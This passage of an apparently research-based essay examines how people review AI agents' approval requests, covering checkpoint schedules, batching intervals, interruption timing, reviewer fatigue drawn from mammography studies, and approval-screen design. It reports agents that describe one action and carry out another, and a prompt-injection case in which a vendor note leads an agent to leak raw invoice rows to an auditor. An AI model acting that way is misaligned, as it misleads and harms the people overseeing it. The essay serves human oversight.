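Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent that worked at a fixed speed and made mistakes at points the researchers had chosen. Participants supervised it as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and cooked in the video game *Overcooked*. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

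Tasks took 229 seconds on average with checkpoints and 265 seconds without, a saving of 13.54%. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing. Most of the saving came from the agent redoing fewer steps. With checkpoints, people confirmed more often but spent 38% less time on each confirmation, since they had fewer steps to think about. Checkpoints cut the total time by about 29% when the mistake came early in the task and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

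All the tasks in this comparison contained a mistake. Each participant also did one task without a mistake, so that they wouldn't expect one every time, but it had no counterpart for comparison. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have no mistake, and checkpoints could only add time to those. The average saving in practice would therefore be smaller than 13.54%.

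Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred a single check at the end. About 77% disagreed that checkpoints had disrupted their flow, but they had no other work for the checkpoints to interrupt.

The experiment did not test approving every step or compare separate requests with batches, but the researchers did simulate randomly placed checkpoints at rates from about one per task to one after nearly every step. Both extremes were slow. The best random rate was only slightly slower than the model's own schedule, so when all steps are about equally reliable, having roughly the right number of checkpoints matters more than placing them exactly. Placement matters more when a few steps are much less reliable than the rest. In another simulation, the model put more of its checkpoints among four steps that each failed a quarter of the time.

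### How long to leave between sittings

Requests that have nothing to do with one another need a different calculation. Suppose that S is the fixed cost of a sitting, λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour, and w is what it costs to delay one request by an hour. If sittings are T hours apart, a request waits T/2 on average, and the cost per hour is

S/T + λwT/2.

A longer interval spreads the fixed cost over more requests but makes each of them wait longer. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

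T = √(2S/(λw)).

Shops use a formula of the same form to decide how much stock to order at a time.

In the earlier example, 60 requests arrive over an eight-hour day, or 7.5 an hour, and each sitting takes five minutes. Suppose that delaying one request by an hour does as much harm as losing three minutes of working time. The best interval between sittings is then 40 minutes, and each sitting covers five requests. If delay does nine times as much harm, the best interval falls to a third of that, about 13 minutes.

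| Cost of delaying one request by an hour | Best interval | Requests per sitting | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2 hours | 15 | 40 seconds |
| 3 minutes | 40 minutes | 5 | 2 minutes |
| 27 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.7 | 6 minutes |

The last column adds each request's share of the sitting to the penalty for its delay. It leaves out the time to decide, which is the same whenever the person does it. Answering at once avoids both the share and the penalty, but the person has to get back to work after every request. Batching is therefore worthwhile only if getting back to work takes longer than the figure in the last column. For someone who needs 60 seconds to do so, batching is worthwhile only in the top row. With a delay penalty of three minutes, the best interval between sittings is 40 minutes, but batching at that interval would still take twice as much time as answering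 every request as it arrives.

The top row describes the four sittings a day from the earlier example, which broke even at a resumption time of 20 seconds. Counting each hour of agent delay as only 20 seconds of the reviewer's time doubles the break-even point to 40 seconds.

Estimating w is the hard part. Its value may be close to zero if the agent has plenty of other work and nobody needs the result today, and high if a colleague is waiting for it. A rough guess is enough, because an estimate four times too high halves the interval, which raises the total cost by only 25%.

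The formula omits several things that could change the answer:

- Collecting five requests in 40 minutes takes five agents if each one stops at its first request.
- Requests often come in bursts, so a fixed timetable would produce some crowded sittings and some empty ones. A team could open a sitting whenever five requests are waiting or the oldest has waited 40 minutes.
- The cost of delay seldom grows evenly. A report due at nine the next morning loses nothing if its request waits from six in the evening until eight, and a great deal if it waits until ten.
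- Circumstances can change while a request waits. A command to clear a folder may be harmless at ten o'clock and destroy a colleague's new file at noon, so the system should check before running an approved action that nothing relevant has changed.
- A person who answers two hours later may have forgotten what the agent was doing and need longer to decide. On the other hand, several requests from the same task may be quicker to judge together.
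- People may make more errors late in a long sitting.

### Waiting for a pause

A system can also hold each request for a minute or two, until the person reaches a pause. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani call this bounded deferral in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*. If the person is busy when an alert arrives, the system waits until they are free or a set time limit runs out, then shows the alert.

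The waits need not be long. At Microsoft, 113 employees wrote rules defining when they were busy, based on which program they were using and whether there was conversation near their computer. Over three days, Horvitz and colleagues recorded 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 52 seconds. With that spread, an alert arriving during a busy spell would wait about 53 seconds on average, because alerts are more likely to arrive during long spells than short ones. Horvitz and colleagues argue that waits would be shorter than the spells, since an alert can arrive partway through one, but this holds only within a single spell and not for the two averages.

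They then used a week of email from two of the employees to calculate what would have happened if a system had alerted them to every message. Holding messages for up to four minutes would have cut the alerts during busy spells from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. For the second person, a limit of little more than a minute would have been enough for urgent messages. These figures were calculated from logs, and neither employee had yet worked this way. The logs also can't show whether people minded interruptions less in the spells their own rules counted as free.

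How long should the limit be? Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, derive a rule for a person who is equally likely to become free at any moment. The system should go on holding an alert as long as

loss from one more minute's delay < chance of becoming free in that minute × cost of interrupting.

If busy spells end at an average rate of one per minute and an interruption takes 60 seconds of the person's time, the right-hand side is 60 seconds per minute. A request that loses three minutes of value per hour loses only three seconds per minute, so the system should wait until the person is free. Waiting would still be better at nine times that rate, or 27 seconds per minute. By this rule, a fixed limit on waiting makes sense only when the loss speeds up at some point, as it would for a ticket price that expires in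 ten minutes. In practice, a limit is also useful because the software may wrongly classify someone as busy all afternoon.

Natural breaks in a person's work are a more precise guide to when to ask than whether the person is free. Iqbal and Bailey (2010), in *Oasis*, look for these breaks, which people who watch a recording of a task tend to place at the same points. *Oasis* distinguishes small, medium and large breaks. A programmer makes a small one when moving from editing code to testing it, a medium one when switching to another file, and a large one when leaving the program for something unrelated.

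In controlled experiments, people resumed their work faster and felt less frustrated when notifications came at a break, and larger breaks helped more. People interrupted in the middle of a task took up to 27% longer to finish it and made up to twice as many errors. The researchers had marked the breaks in advance and sent the notifications by hand. The Oasis system automates this with statistical models that detect breaks from a person's computer activity, and programs can set it to hold a message until the next small, medium or large break. It can detect large breaks in any program, but it needs a separate add-on for each program to detect small and medium ones, and at the time it had add-ons for only two programs.

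In the opening case, such a system would have let the programmer finish the sentence or paragraph before showing the delete command. Suppose this wait averages a minute and halves the 60 seconds the programmer needs to get back into the work afterwards. If each hour of delay loses three minutes, each request would lose three seconds by waiting and save 30. The total loss per request would be 33 seconds, compared with 60 if the programmer answered at once and 120 with a sitting every 40 minutes. The halving is a guess, but a short hold loses so little time that it should be worthwhile even if waiting for a break saves only five or ten seconds. It doesn't help with a request that arrives while the person is in a long meeting or asleep.

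### Experiments with set times for messages

Evidence on handling requests at set times comes mostly from studies of phone notifications and email. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, with 237 smartphone owners in India. An app delivered their notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or never, and they answered a survey each evening for two weeks. They could still open any app whenever they liked. The first four rows of the table show average ratings on a seven-point scale.

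| | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt productive | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Felt stressed | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Felt anxious | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Felt they were missing notifications | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Phone unlocks | 57 | 50 | 37 | 46 |

Receiving notifications in three batches a day made people feel more productive and less stressed, but also more worried about missing something. Hourly batches reliably changed only how interrupted they felt. People who got no notifications were more anxious than those who got them as usual. If approval requests affect people the same way, reviewing them every 40 minutes may be too frequent to bring much relief, and reviewers should at least know when they will see the requests being held for them.

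The experiment has some weaknesses. Apart from the unlocks, the results are all participants' own ratings, and nobody measured how much work the participants did. The researchers excluded 108 people who did not complete enough surveys. They also compared many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so a few differences could be due to chance.

The results for email are weaker. Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, asked 124 adults, most of them students, to check their email three times a day for one week and as often as they could for another. Daily stress averaged 1.46 in the restricted week and 1.55 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 4. Looking back on each week as a whole, participants rated the two as equally stressful and felt no more productive in one than in the other. They had volunteered for a study aimed at people who sometimes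 felt overwhelmed by email, so others might notice even less difference.

They also found it hard to keep to the limit. Those told to check three times a day checked 4.7 times on average. Someone who knows several agents are waiting may well check early too, and each extra check adds a fixed overhead that the interval formula does not include.

*Email Duration, Batching and Self-interruption* (Mark, Iqbal and colleagues, 2016) found that employees who did their email in batches were no less stressed than the others. The study logged the computer use of 40 employees at a large company for about 12 working days and measured their stress with heart monitors. Eleven did most of their email in two or three periods of the day, 23 checked it steadily and six did a mixture. The batchers rated their productivity higher than the mixed group did, but only on days when they spent a lot of time on email.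 Because the employees had chosen their own habits, the comparison cannot show what batching would do for someone who now checks steadily.

Mark and colleagues also cite two results that count against fixed times. In a survey, people who checked email as it arrived reported a lower mental load than those who checked at set times. In another study, people who switched to handling email once a day spent much less time on it but were no less stressed. Control over the timing may matter as much as the timetable. In Mark and colleagues' own data, on days with a lot of email, people who mostly checked of their own accord felt more productive than those who mostly responded to notifications.

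Together, the experiments give a team reason to offer two or three fixed sittings a day to people who want them, but they don't show that these people will get more work done. Waiting can also be more disruptive with approvals than with email, because the sender of an unread email can usually get on with something else, while an unanswered approval request can stop an agent completely.

### Requests that should never wait

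An agent should interrupt a person at once when the damage grows while it waits for an answer. For example, it might find that a password has leaked and ask to cancel it, or it might have stopped halfway through a database change, leaving customers unable to log in. Some dangerous requests are not urgent. The command to delete the remote branches could have waited until the next day, because the branches stay where they are until somebody answers.

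The agent can avoid some of these emergencies by asking earlier. If a database change cannot safely stop in the middle, the agent should ask about the whole change before it begins, when a delay does no harm. Likewise, at six in the evening it should ask any questions it can foresee about its overnight work.

A request can also become urgent because a lot of work depends on it. If nine agents are stuck behind one decision, an hour's delay wastes nine agent-hours instead of one. In the earlier example, this would justify a sitting every 13 minutes instead of every 40, though interrupting the reviewer once would probably be better still.

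An agent should also tell the person immediately when something has already gone wrong, even though this isn't an approval request. If it finds that it has deleted the wrong files, each hour of delay makes them harder to recover, and other agents may be working from the damaged copy.

High-stakes actions need a separate safeguard, because a schedule designed only to save time can leave them unchecked. The checkpoint model is unlikely to schedule a check at a step that succeeds 99% of the time, even if that step sends a large payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checks for such actions, however reliable the agent seems. A person has to check a payment before the agent sends it. The system can delay the request until the person reaches a pause, as long as the agent also delays the payment.

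Whatever the schedule, running out of time should never count as approval. When a held request reaches its time limit, the system can show it to a busy person or pass it to a colleague with the authority to decide. If nobody answers, the action should stay blocked.

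## Deciding how many requests to take in one sitting

When a system holds requests back, somebody has to decide how many to review at once. No published experiment seems to have compared how people judge the same AI actions in a batch and as they arrive. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It suggests that people review requests less closely as a session fills up, but only as a hypothesis for others to test. Anthropic's testers did refuse fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions (5%, compared with 17% earlier), but they were answering requests as they arrived while doing other work.

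*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) is the closest study of people reviewing agents' work in practice, though it covers reviews on separate occasions rather than in one sitting. It analyses 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. They approved 30.1% of the code in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones, and their requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers became more likely to approve code, and 28% became less likely. Approvals may have risen overall because reviewers grew careless or because the code improved.

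Breast screening offers much better data. A trained reader looks at one woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) after another's, nearly all of which are normal, and decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. Recalling a healthy woman is like refusing a harmless request, and missing a cancer is like approving a harmful one.

### Batched and interrupted reading

Some radiologists read mammograms in the middle of a busy clinic, and others set aside time to read a batch. *Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms* (2021) compares the two practices using about 59,000 ordinary mammograms and 31,000 with tomosynthesis, which adds a three-dimensional image.

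| | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, interrupted | 113 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary, batched | 100 | 4.3 |
| With tomosynthesis, interrupted | 83 | 5.4 |
| With tomosynthesis, batched | 70 | 5.4 |

Batching was associated with 13 fewer recalls per 1,000 examinations for both kinds of image, and with no significant change in cancer detection. But the batches contained only about 80 detected cancers, so a drop of nearly a quarter in detection can't be ruled out.

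Other comparisons mostly agree. AuntMinnie's *Immediate mammo read offers little more than instant gratification* reports that radiologists who read mammograms immediately recalled more women than those who read them in batches, without finding significantly more cancers. In AuntMinnie's *COVID-19 shows that offline mammography reading reduces recall rates*, switching to batches made no significant difference for radiologists who had been recalling fewer than 10% of women. *Impact of Immediate Interpretation of Screening Tomosynthesis Mammography on Performance Metrics*, based on 5,518 examinations, found no significant difference in recalls or cancer detection.

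These studies compare existing records, in which batching usually came with a quiet room and dedicated time. The benefit may therefore come from the quiet rather than the batching. A team that asks people to clear 15 requests between meetings, with chat messages arriving throughout, may not get the same benefit.

Interruptions may also cause different errors in approval work than in screening. A distracted radiologist who isn't sure can recall the woman and decide later, whereas a distracted programmer gets back to work fastest by clicking "allow". If interruptions push people towards whichever answer postpones the thinking, they would cause false alarms in screening and misses in approvals. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues reported that developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were more likely to say they had approved code they didn't fully understand,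 though the correlation was weak.

### Long runs of mammograms

In England, two readers examine every woman's mammograms, normally in the same order. If readers make more mistakes as they tire, both will make them on the same women. *Effect of using the same vs different order for second readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of 1.2 million women at 46 centres, in which the second reader worked through a random half of the batches in the opposite order. The median batch had 35 women. The pairs found cancer in 0.88% of women when their orders differed and in 0.87% when they matched.

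This result rules out less than it seems to. Suppose a reader's catch rate is a in the first half of a batch and b in the second, the two readers miss cancers independently, and one recall is enough to detect a cancer. Reversing one reader's order then raises the pair's catch rate by

(a − b)² ÷ 2.

If a reader's catch rate falls from 90% in the first half of a batch to 80% in the second, the pair's catch rate gains only half a percentage point. The trial's 95% interval includes an increase of up to about 5% in cancers caught, or about four points in the pair's catch rate. By this formula, a gain that large would require each reader's rate to fall by nearly 30 points between the two halves. The trial therefore shows that readers' performance didn't collapse within a batch, but it could easily have missed a gradual decline.

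In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested this more directly using the trial's records. They followed each of the 360 readers from one break to the next, counting any gap of 20 minutes or more as a break.

| Women examined since the last break | Recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the sitting | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

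The detection rate did not change significantly over the 200 women, which took most readers more than two hours. Readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms as they went on, and the researchers recommend letting them read up to 200 cases in one session.

Recalls fell whichever direction the readers went through a batch, so the order of the women doesn't explain the drop. It is less certain that the detection rate held steady. The study estimates the change in the odds of detecting a cancer for every five additional women. Compounded over 200 women, that change is a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

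A larger set of records from Norway does show a decline. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*. The last column gives d′, which measures how well the radiologists told cancers from normal cases and is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Position in the batch | Catch rate | False alarms, as a share of healthy women | d′ |
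|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 |
| 60 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.8 |

The English and Norwegian results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Between positions 10 and 200, the cancers found by Norwegian radiologists fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, a 10% drop that is well within the English interval. Both groups may have found slightly fewer cancers at later positions, with only the Norwegian records showing it clearly.

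The Norwegian catch rates are somewhat too high, because a cancer counted as missed only if the other radiologist had spotted it. Backmann and colleagues also left the first three positions out of their model. Readers found far more cancers there, apparently because colleagues had sometimes alerted them to suspicious cases.

The study's suggested batch size is 60 to 70, but its figures don't show a limit at that point. The model assumes a smooth trend, so it couldn't have found a sudden drop at 60 if there was one. The suggestion rests partly on reading time. Earlier research found that fatigue begins after a little over 20 minutes, and reading 60 women's cases at 20 to 30 seconds each takes 20 to 30 minutes.

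Radiologists also raise fewer false alarms after the first few cases in a sitting. Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening*, studied 15 American radiologists and 121,652 examinations. After adjusting for differences between patients and times of day, they found that the false-alarm rate fell from 11.5% on the first case to 9.4% after three, while the share of cancers caught did not change significantly. Much of the benefit of batching may therefore come within the first few items.

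### How a moving threshold fits both countries

In the Norwegian table, d′ hardly changes over 300 cases, meaning the radiologists could tell cancers from normal cases about as well at the end as at the beginning. But their decision threshold shifted: they wanted stronger evidence before flagging a case, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections.

The number of detections lost when a reader raises the threshold for flagging a case depends on where the threshold started. If a reader's d′ stays at 2.8, cutting false alarms from 20% to 10% lowers the catch rate by four points, from 97.5% to 93.6%. Cutting them from 2% to 1% lowers it by nine points, from 77% to 68%. The loss is smaller from a low starting threshold because few cancers look only faintly suspicious, so the cases the reader stops flagging are mostly false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that a difference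 in starting thresholds explains why Norway lost more detections than England, though the two countries also screen different women at different intervals.

They liken the shift to the prevalence effect, which also raises the threshold and shortens the search. The shorter search seems to matter less here than the higher threshold, since Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for only 17% of the fall in cancers found.

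People who approve an agent's requests are probably reluctant to refuse them from the start, since Claude Code users refuse only about 3%. A long sitting could therefore reduce the number of problems they catch by more than it did for the radiologists.

Whether the shift does harm on balance depends on how much worse a miss is than a false refusal. Suppose an approver changes as the Norwegian radiologists did between positions 10 and 150, and that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. For every 1,000 requests, the approver makes 11 fewer false refusals, but the chance of missing the harmful one rises by 2.7 percentage points. If a false refusal wastes one minute and a miss wastes 1,000, the shift saves 11 minutes on false refusals and loses an average of 27 on misses.

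The radiologists also read about a third faster by position 150. For someone who normally takes 8 seconds per request, that would save about another 45 minutes per 1,000 requests, making the long sitting worthwhile unless a miss takes more than about 2,100 minutes, or just over four working days, to fix. Recovering from the loss of a production database can easily take longer than that. Requests with such high stakes belong in short sittings, even if a long one suits everything else.

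### Fifty scans

*Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* (Jones, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy tended to worsen once a batch went beyond 50 scans. In the study, 43 mammogram readers learned to interpret a short form of breast MRI. They read 125 scans in batches of whatever size they liked and saw the correct answer after each scan. The 15 readers who did all 125 in one go showed a similar pattern, so the decline was probably not just due to worse readers choosing longer batches.

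An MRI scan contains more images than a mammogram, and half the readers were new to the method. At the median speeds of the two groups, 50 scans took 47 to 65 minutes. Nearly half of the women in the test had cancer, and the answers didn't affect any patient's care, so the figure of 50 is weak evidence about ordinary screening and even weaker evidence about approvals. Still, the result suggests that people tire sooner when each item takes more work and they have less practice.

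### Laboratory research on vigilance

Laboratory research predicts much worse results than these. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a specially made clock for two hours and report whenever the hand jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more of the jumps after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such sessions to 30 minutes. Many later experiments found the same decline in detection over time, called the vigilance decrement. Rules based on this research now require breaks every 20 to 30 minutes for people who screen airport baggage, and every 10 to 15 minutes for those who examine cervical samples.

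Tests in real workplaces are rare, and their results are less consistent. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four before their own, including the Norwegian study. Of the other three, one found that wartime radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later one found no decline among 16 radar operators. In the third, baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour, taking breaks when they chose, caught as many simulated threats as those who worked for the usual 20 minutes. Performance declined only when bags came quickly.

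In the laboratory clock test, the signal is a brief jump of the hand, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. An approval request, like a mammogram, stays on the screen until someone makes a decision. But when the queue is growing and nine agents are waiting, conditions may be closer to those in the laboratory, because the approver, like the baggage screeners, then has to keep up with incoming work.

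### What protects the screeners

| | Breast screening | Approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | In England, at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year | Varies, and the command may be new to the person |
| Pace | The reader decides, within a heavy workload | The person decides, unless waiting agents create pressure |
| Breaks | The reader usually chooses | The person can choose in a batch but not in a stream |
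| Second opinion | A second reader, with arbitration if they disagree | Usually none |
| Interruptions | Few in a dedicated reading room | Few in a protected sitting, and constant in a stream |
| Evidence | In the images, if it is visible at all | Often outside the prompt, in a script or a colleague's plans |

A team can easily copy the conditions for pace, breaks and quiet. According to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*, Canadian clinics give radiologists a dark, quiet space and uninterrupted time to read 40 to 100 scans. For approvals, a team could mute messages and let the reviewer stop whenever they like.

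Expertise may matter most, but it is harder to supply. Experts can often tell at first glance that something in a mammogram is wrong, so a shorter search does less harm to their accuracy. Few people have seen enough dangerous shell commands to recognize one that quickly. Inexperience can also change the kind of error, because a tired novice may become more suspicious instead of less. A study reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2022) found that less-experienced radiologists were more likely to ask for further imaging when they read tomosynthesis images later in the day.

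Double reading helps patients, but it doesn't explain the steady English results, because Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used only first readers' decisions. An approver working alone has no second reader to catch what they let through, so even a small decline matters more.

### Decision fatigue and the parole boards

People who recommend short sittings often cite decision fatigue, the idea that making choices uses up a mental resource and leaves people inclined to take the easiest option. The best-known evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who sat on parole boards. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and after a meal break the rate returned to about 65%.

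Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. They won about 15% of the time, compared with about 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed to another possible cause. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will hand down more refusals at the end of a session. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce a considerable part of the drop without any fatigue.

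Later evidence has also weakened the theory behind the study. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment with more than 2,000 people to test whether one effortful task weakened self-control on the next, and found an effect close to zero. People do get tired, but the reported fall from 65% to almost nothing within one session is not a sound basis for deciding how many requests to take in one sitting.

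The dispute about case order also applies to approval logs. Agents tend to read files and run tests early in a task, and to publish, deploy or delete things near the end. If people refuse more requests late in a sitting, the cause may be riskier requests rather than the length of the sitting. Shuffling the order of a batch would separate the two explanations.

Giving the easy answer more often doesn't prove that a reviewer is tired, either. The English mammogram readers gave their easy answer, "normal", more and more often, while their work improved by most measures.

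### Choosing a size

Fifteen requests or 20 minutes, whichever comes first, is a sensible starting limit for one sitting. The 60 requests a day in the earlier example would take four sittings, each under eight minutes at 30 seconds of careful reading per request. The Norwegian screeners' catch rate fell by only 0.2 points between positions 10 and 20, so the screening data show no large decline over so short a run. The limit is cautious because approvers lack the screeners' practice and usually have no second reader. The time limit matters when requests are complicated, since three unfamiliar database changes can take longer than 15 routine commands.

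Very small sittings may also lead to more false alarms. If Abbey and colleagues' result applies here, false alarms are most common in the first few items of a sitting, and someone who opens the queue every 13 minutes for one or two requests reviews only those. That may be acceptable for urgent work, but it is a reason not to split a batch more than is needed to keep waits short enough.

People should take breaks when they want them, and a fixed timetable is worth enforcing only if tests show that performance declines. In the English records, readers were slower and more likely to recall women for more tests after a break, and more so after a night away than after 20 minutes. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study at one centre, also found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in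 the next ten. The extra recalls found no more cancers, so they are considered a nuisance in breast screening. Where approving a bad action does far more harm than refusing a good one, a team might accept some extra suspicion after breaks, but should check that it leads reviewers to catch more bad actions.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. Rotation would also give the approver practice at the work the agent does.

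**Order.** The highest-stakes requests should come first, while the person is reading slowly and is most ready to refuse. *The Decision Packet* (2026), a practitioner's account of settling 15 questions from an agent in one sitting, similarly recommends deciding the exceptions individually before accepting the routine items as a group. The order matters because the tool's bulk button accepts every undecided item that has a recommendation, including items hidden by a filter. Someone who filters for routine upgrades and clicks the button could also approve a payments upgrade that should have waited.

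Sorting requests with the riskiest first leaves a long run of mostly harmless ones at the end, where the person least expects a harmful request that the sorting misjudged. Moving a few randomly chosen requests from the end to the front would mean that the person looks more closely at some of those misjudged requests.

**A second reviewer.** If two people already review the same batch, one of them should work backwards within each risk group, so that both still see the most serious requests early. This takes no extra time, but the gain is likely to be small. If each reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% in the first half to 40% in the second, and one refusal blocks the action, using opposite orders raises the pair's catch rate from 80% to 88%. If each reviewer's rate falls from 17% to 5%, as with Anthropic's testers, the gain is less than one percentage point. Adding a second reviewer improves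 the catch rate far more than reversing the order, but doubles the reading time. Diagnostic Imaging reports that double reading with arbitration found more cancers than single reading and led to fewer recalls. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer should not benefit from the approval, which rules out a colleague waiting for the same agent to finish.

### Signs that a sitting is too long

One sign that a sitting is too long is that the time people take to decide stops depending on the request. This is a better sign than faster decisions or fewer refusals, which are not enough because the English readers showed both without a clear loss of detection. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, warns about approvals that take a flat two seconds however complex the action. A team can compare the time people spend on long or unfamiliar commands and on routine ones, early and late in the sitting.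 The person is probably still reading if both get faster but the gap remains, and may have stopped if the gap closes.

Recording the share of requests that people accept in bulk is also useful. *The Decision Packet* describes marking these approvals separately from individual ones, which shows whether someone approved a request in bulk but not how carefully they reviewed it. If people start using the bulk button at the same point in every sitting, regardless of what is left in the queue, the sitting should probably end before that point.

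A team can tell whether a sitting is too long only by planting harmful and harmless requests and comparing how many of each people refuse in the first and last thirds. If people refuse fewer of both kinds late in the sitting, they have probably become more reluctant to refuse anything, and a reminder of the harm a missed request can do may help as much as a rest. If they catch fewer harmful requests but refuse as many harmless ones as before, they are getting worse at telling the two apart, and the sitting should be shorter. By the earlier estimate, each third needs about 135 planted harmful requests to reveal a fall in the share caught from 80% to 65%, so a small team will need to pool several months of results.

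## Choosing what the person is shown: a command, its consequences, a plan or finished work

Short review sessions don't help if the screen leaves out the fact that makes a request harmful. The programmer in the opening case could have seen the branch deletion in any of four forms.

| What the person reviews | What the screen might show | What the person could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A command | A delete command and 14 branch names | That it acts on the shared server |
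| Its consequences | "Removes 14 branches from the shared server. Colleagues changed three of them this month." | Anything the system failed to detect |
| A plan | "Step 2: delete old branches" | That the step includes the shared server |
| Finished work | "Deleted 14 old branches" | Whose branches they were, and by then they are gone |

### A command

In the 31 reports of unclear prompts in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some commands were too long to follow and others were too short to reveal anything. One user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked for the file, edited it and searched it, and included an option to stop being asked about "sed -i", a file-editing command. By choosing that option, a user who only wanted to change one word could have let Codex use the command to edit any file without asking.

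The study's 290 reports come from bug trackers, forums and security researchers, so they don't show how often ordinary prompts are unclear.

People also differ in how much of the prompt they read. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of what they do.

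| What respondents said they do with a request | Share |
|---|---|
| Read it carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim it | 33.6% |
| Check the file it names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

In answer to another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so people's accounts of their own attention depend on how the question is worded. The survey is more useful for showing what makes people look harder. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. A prompt that starts with whether a request is one of these kinds would at least suit the way people say they read.

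The description of an action can also be wrong. One interviewee approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they expected. When Zhou and colleagues observed people using commercial agents, the most frequent agent error was describing one action and carrying out another. The approval prompt should therefore take its text from the software that will run the action, and the system should ask again if the action changes after approval.

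### The consequences

Some requests look harmless even to a person who understands them fully. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows email, has approved the auditor and expects a report, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

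Harmless steps can also add up to harm without an attacker. Suppose an agent asks to share a folder with a contractor, and an hour later asks to move signed customer contracts into it. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they give the contractor the contracts. Someone who answers them separately, with other work in between, has to remember the first to see the problem with the second. In a batch, the two requests can appear side by side, and refusing either one prevents the disclosure.

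This is a good argument for reviewing related requests together, but the system has to detect that they are related. If the two requests are third and fourteenth in a batch of 15, they are not much easier to connect than when they were shown an hour apart.

Hossain and colleagues tested four interfaces for presenting this kind of evidence. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. Everyone answered 12 requests, half of them harmful, for 960 decisions in total. The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of every earlier step. The fourth arranged the same facts as the log around a statement of the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Volunteers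 using it had to judge for themselves whether that broke the user's instructions.

| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the rows above | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
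| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Those who saw the log approved far fewer harmful requests than those who saw a short description. They also refused slightly more legitimate requests, but the rise in d′ means they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The log interface added both the user's instructions and the history, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. An interface that repeats the user's own words is much easier to build than one that shows the history.

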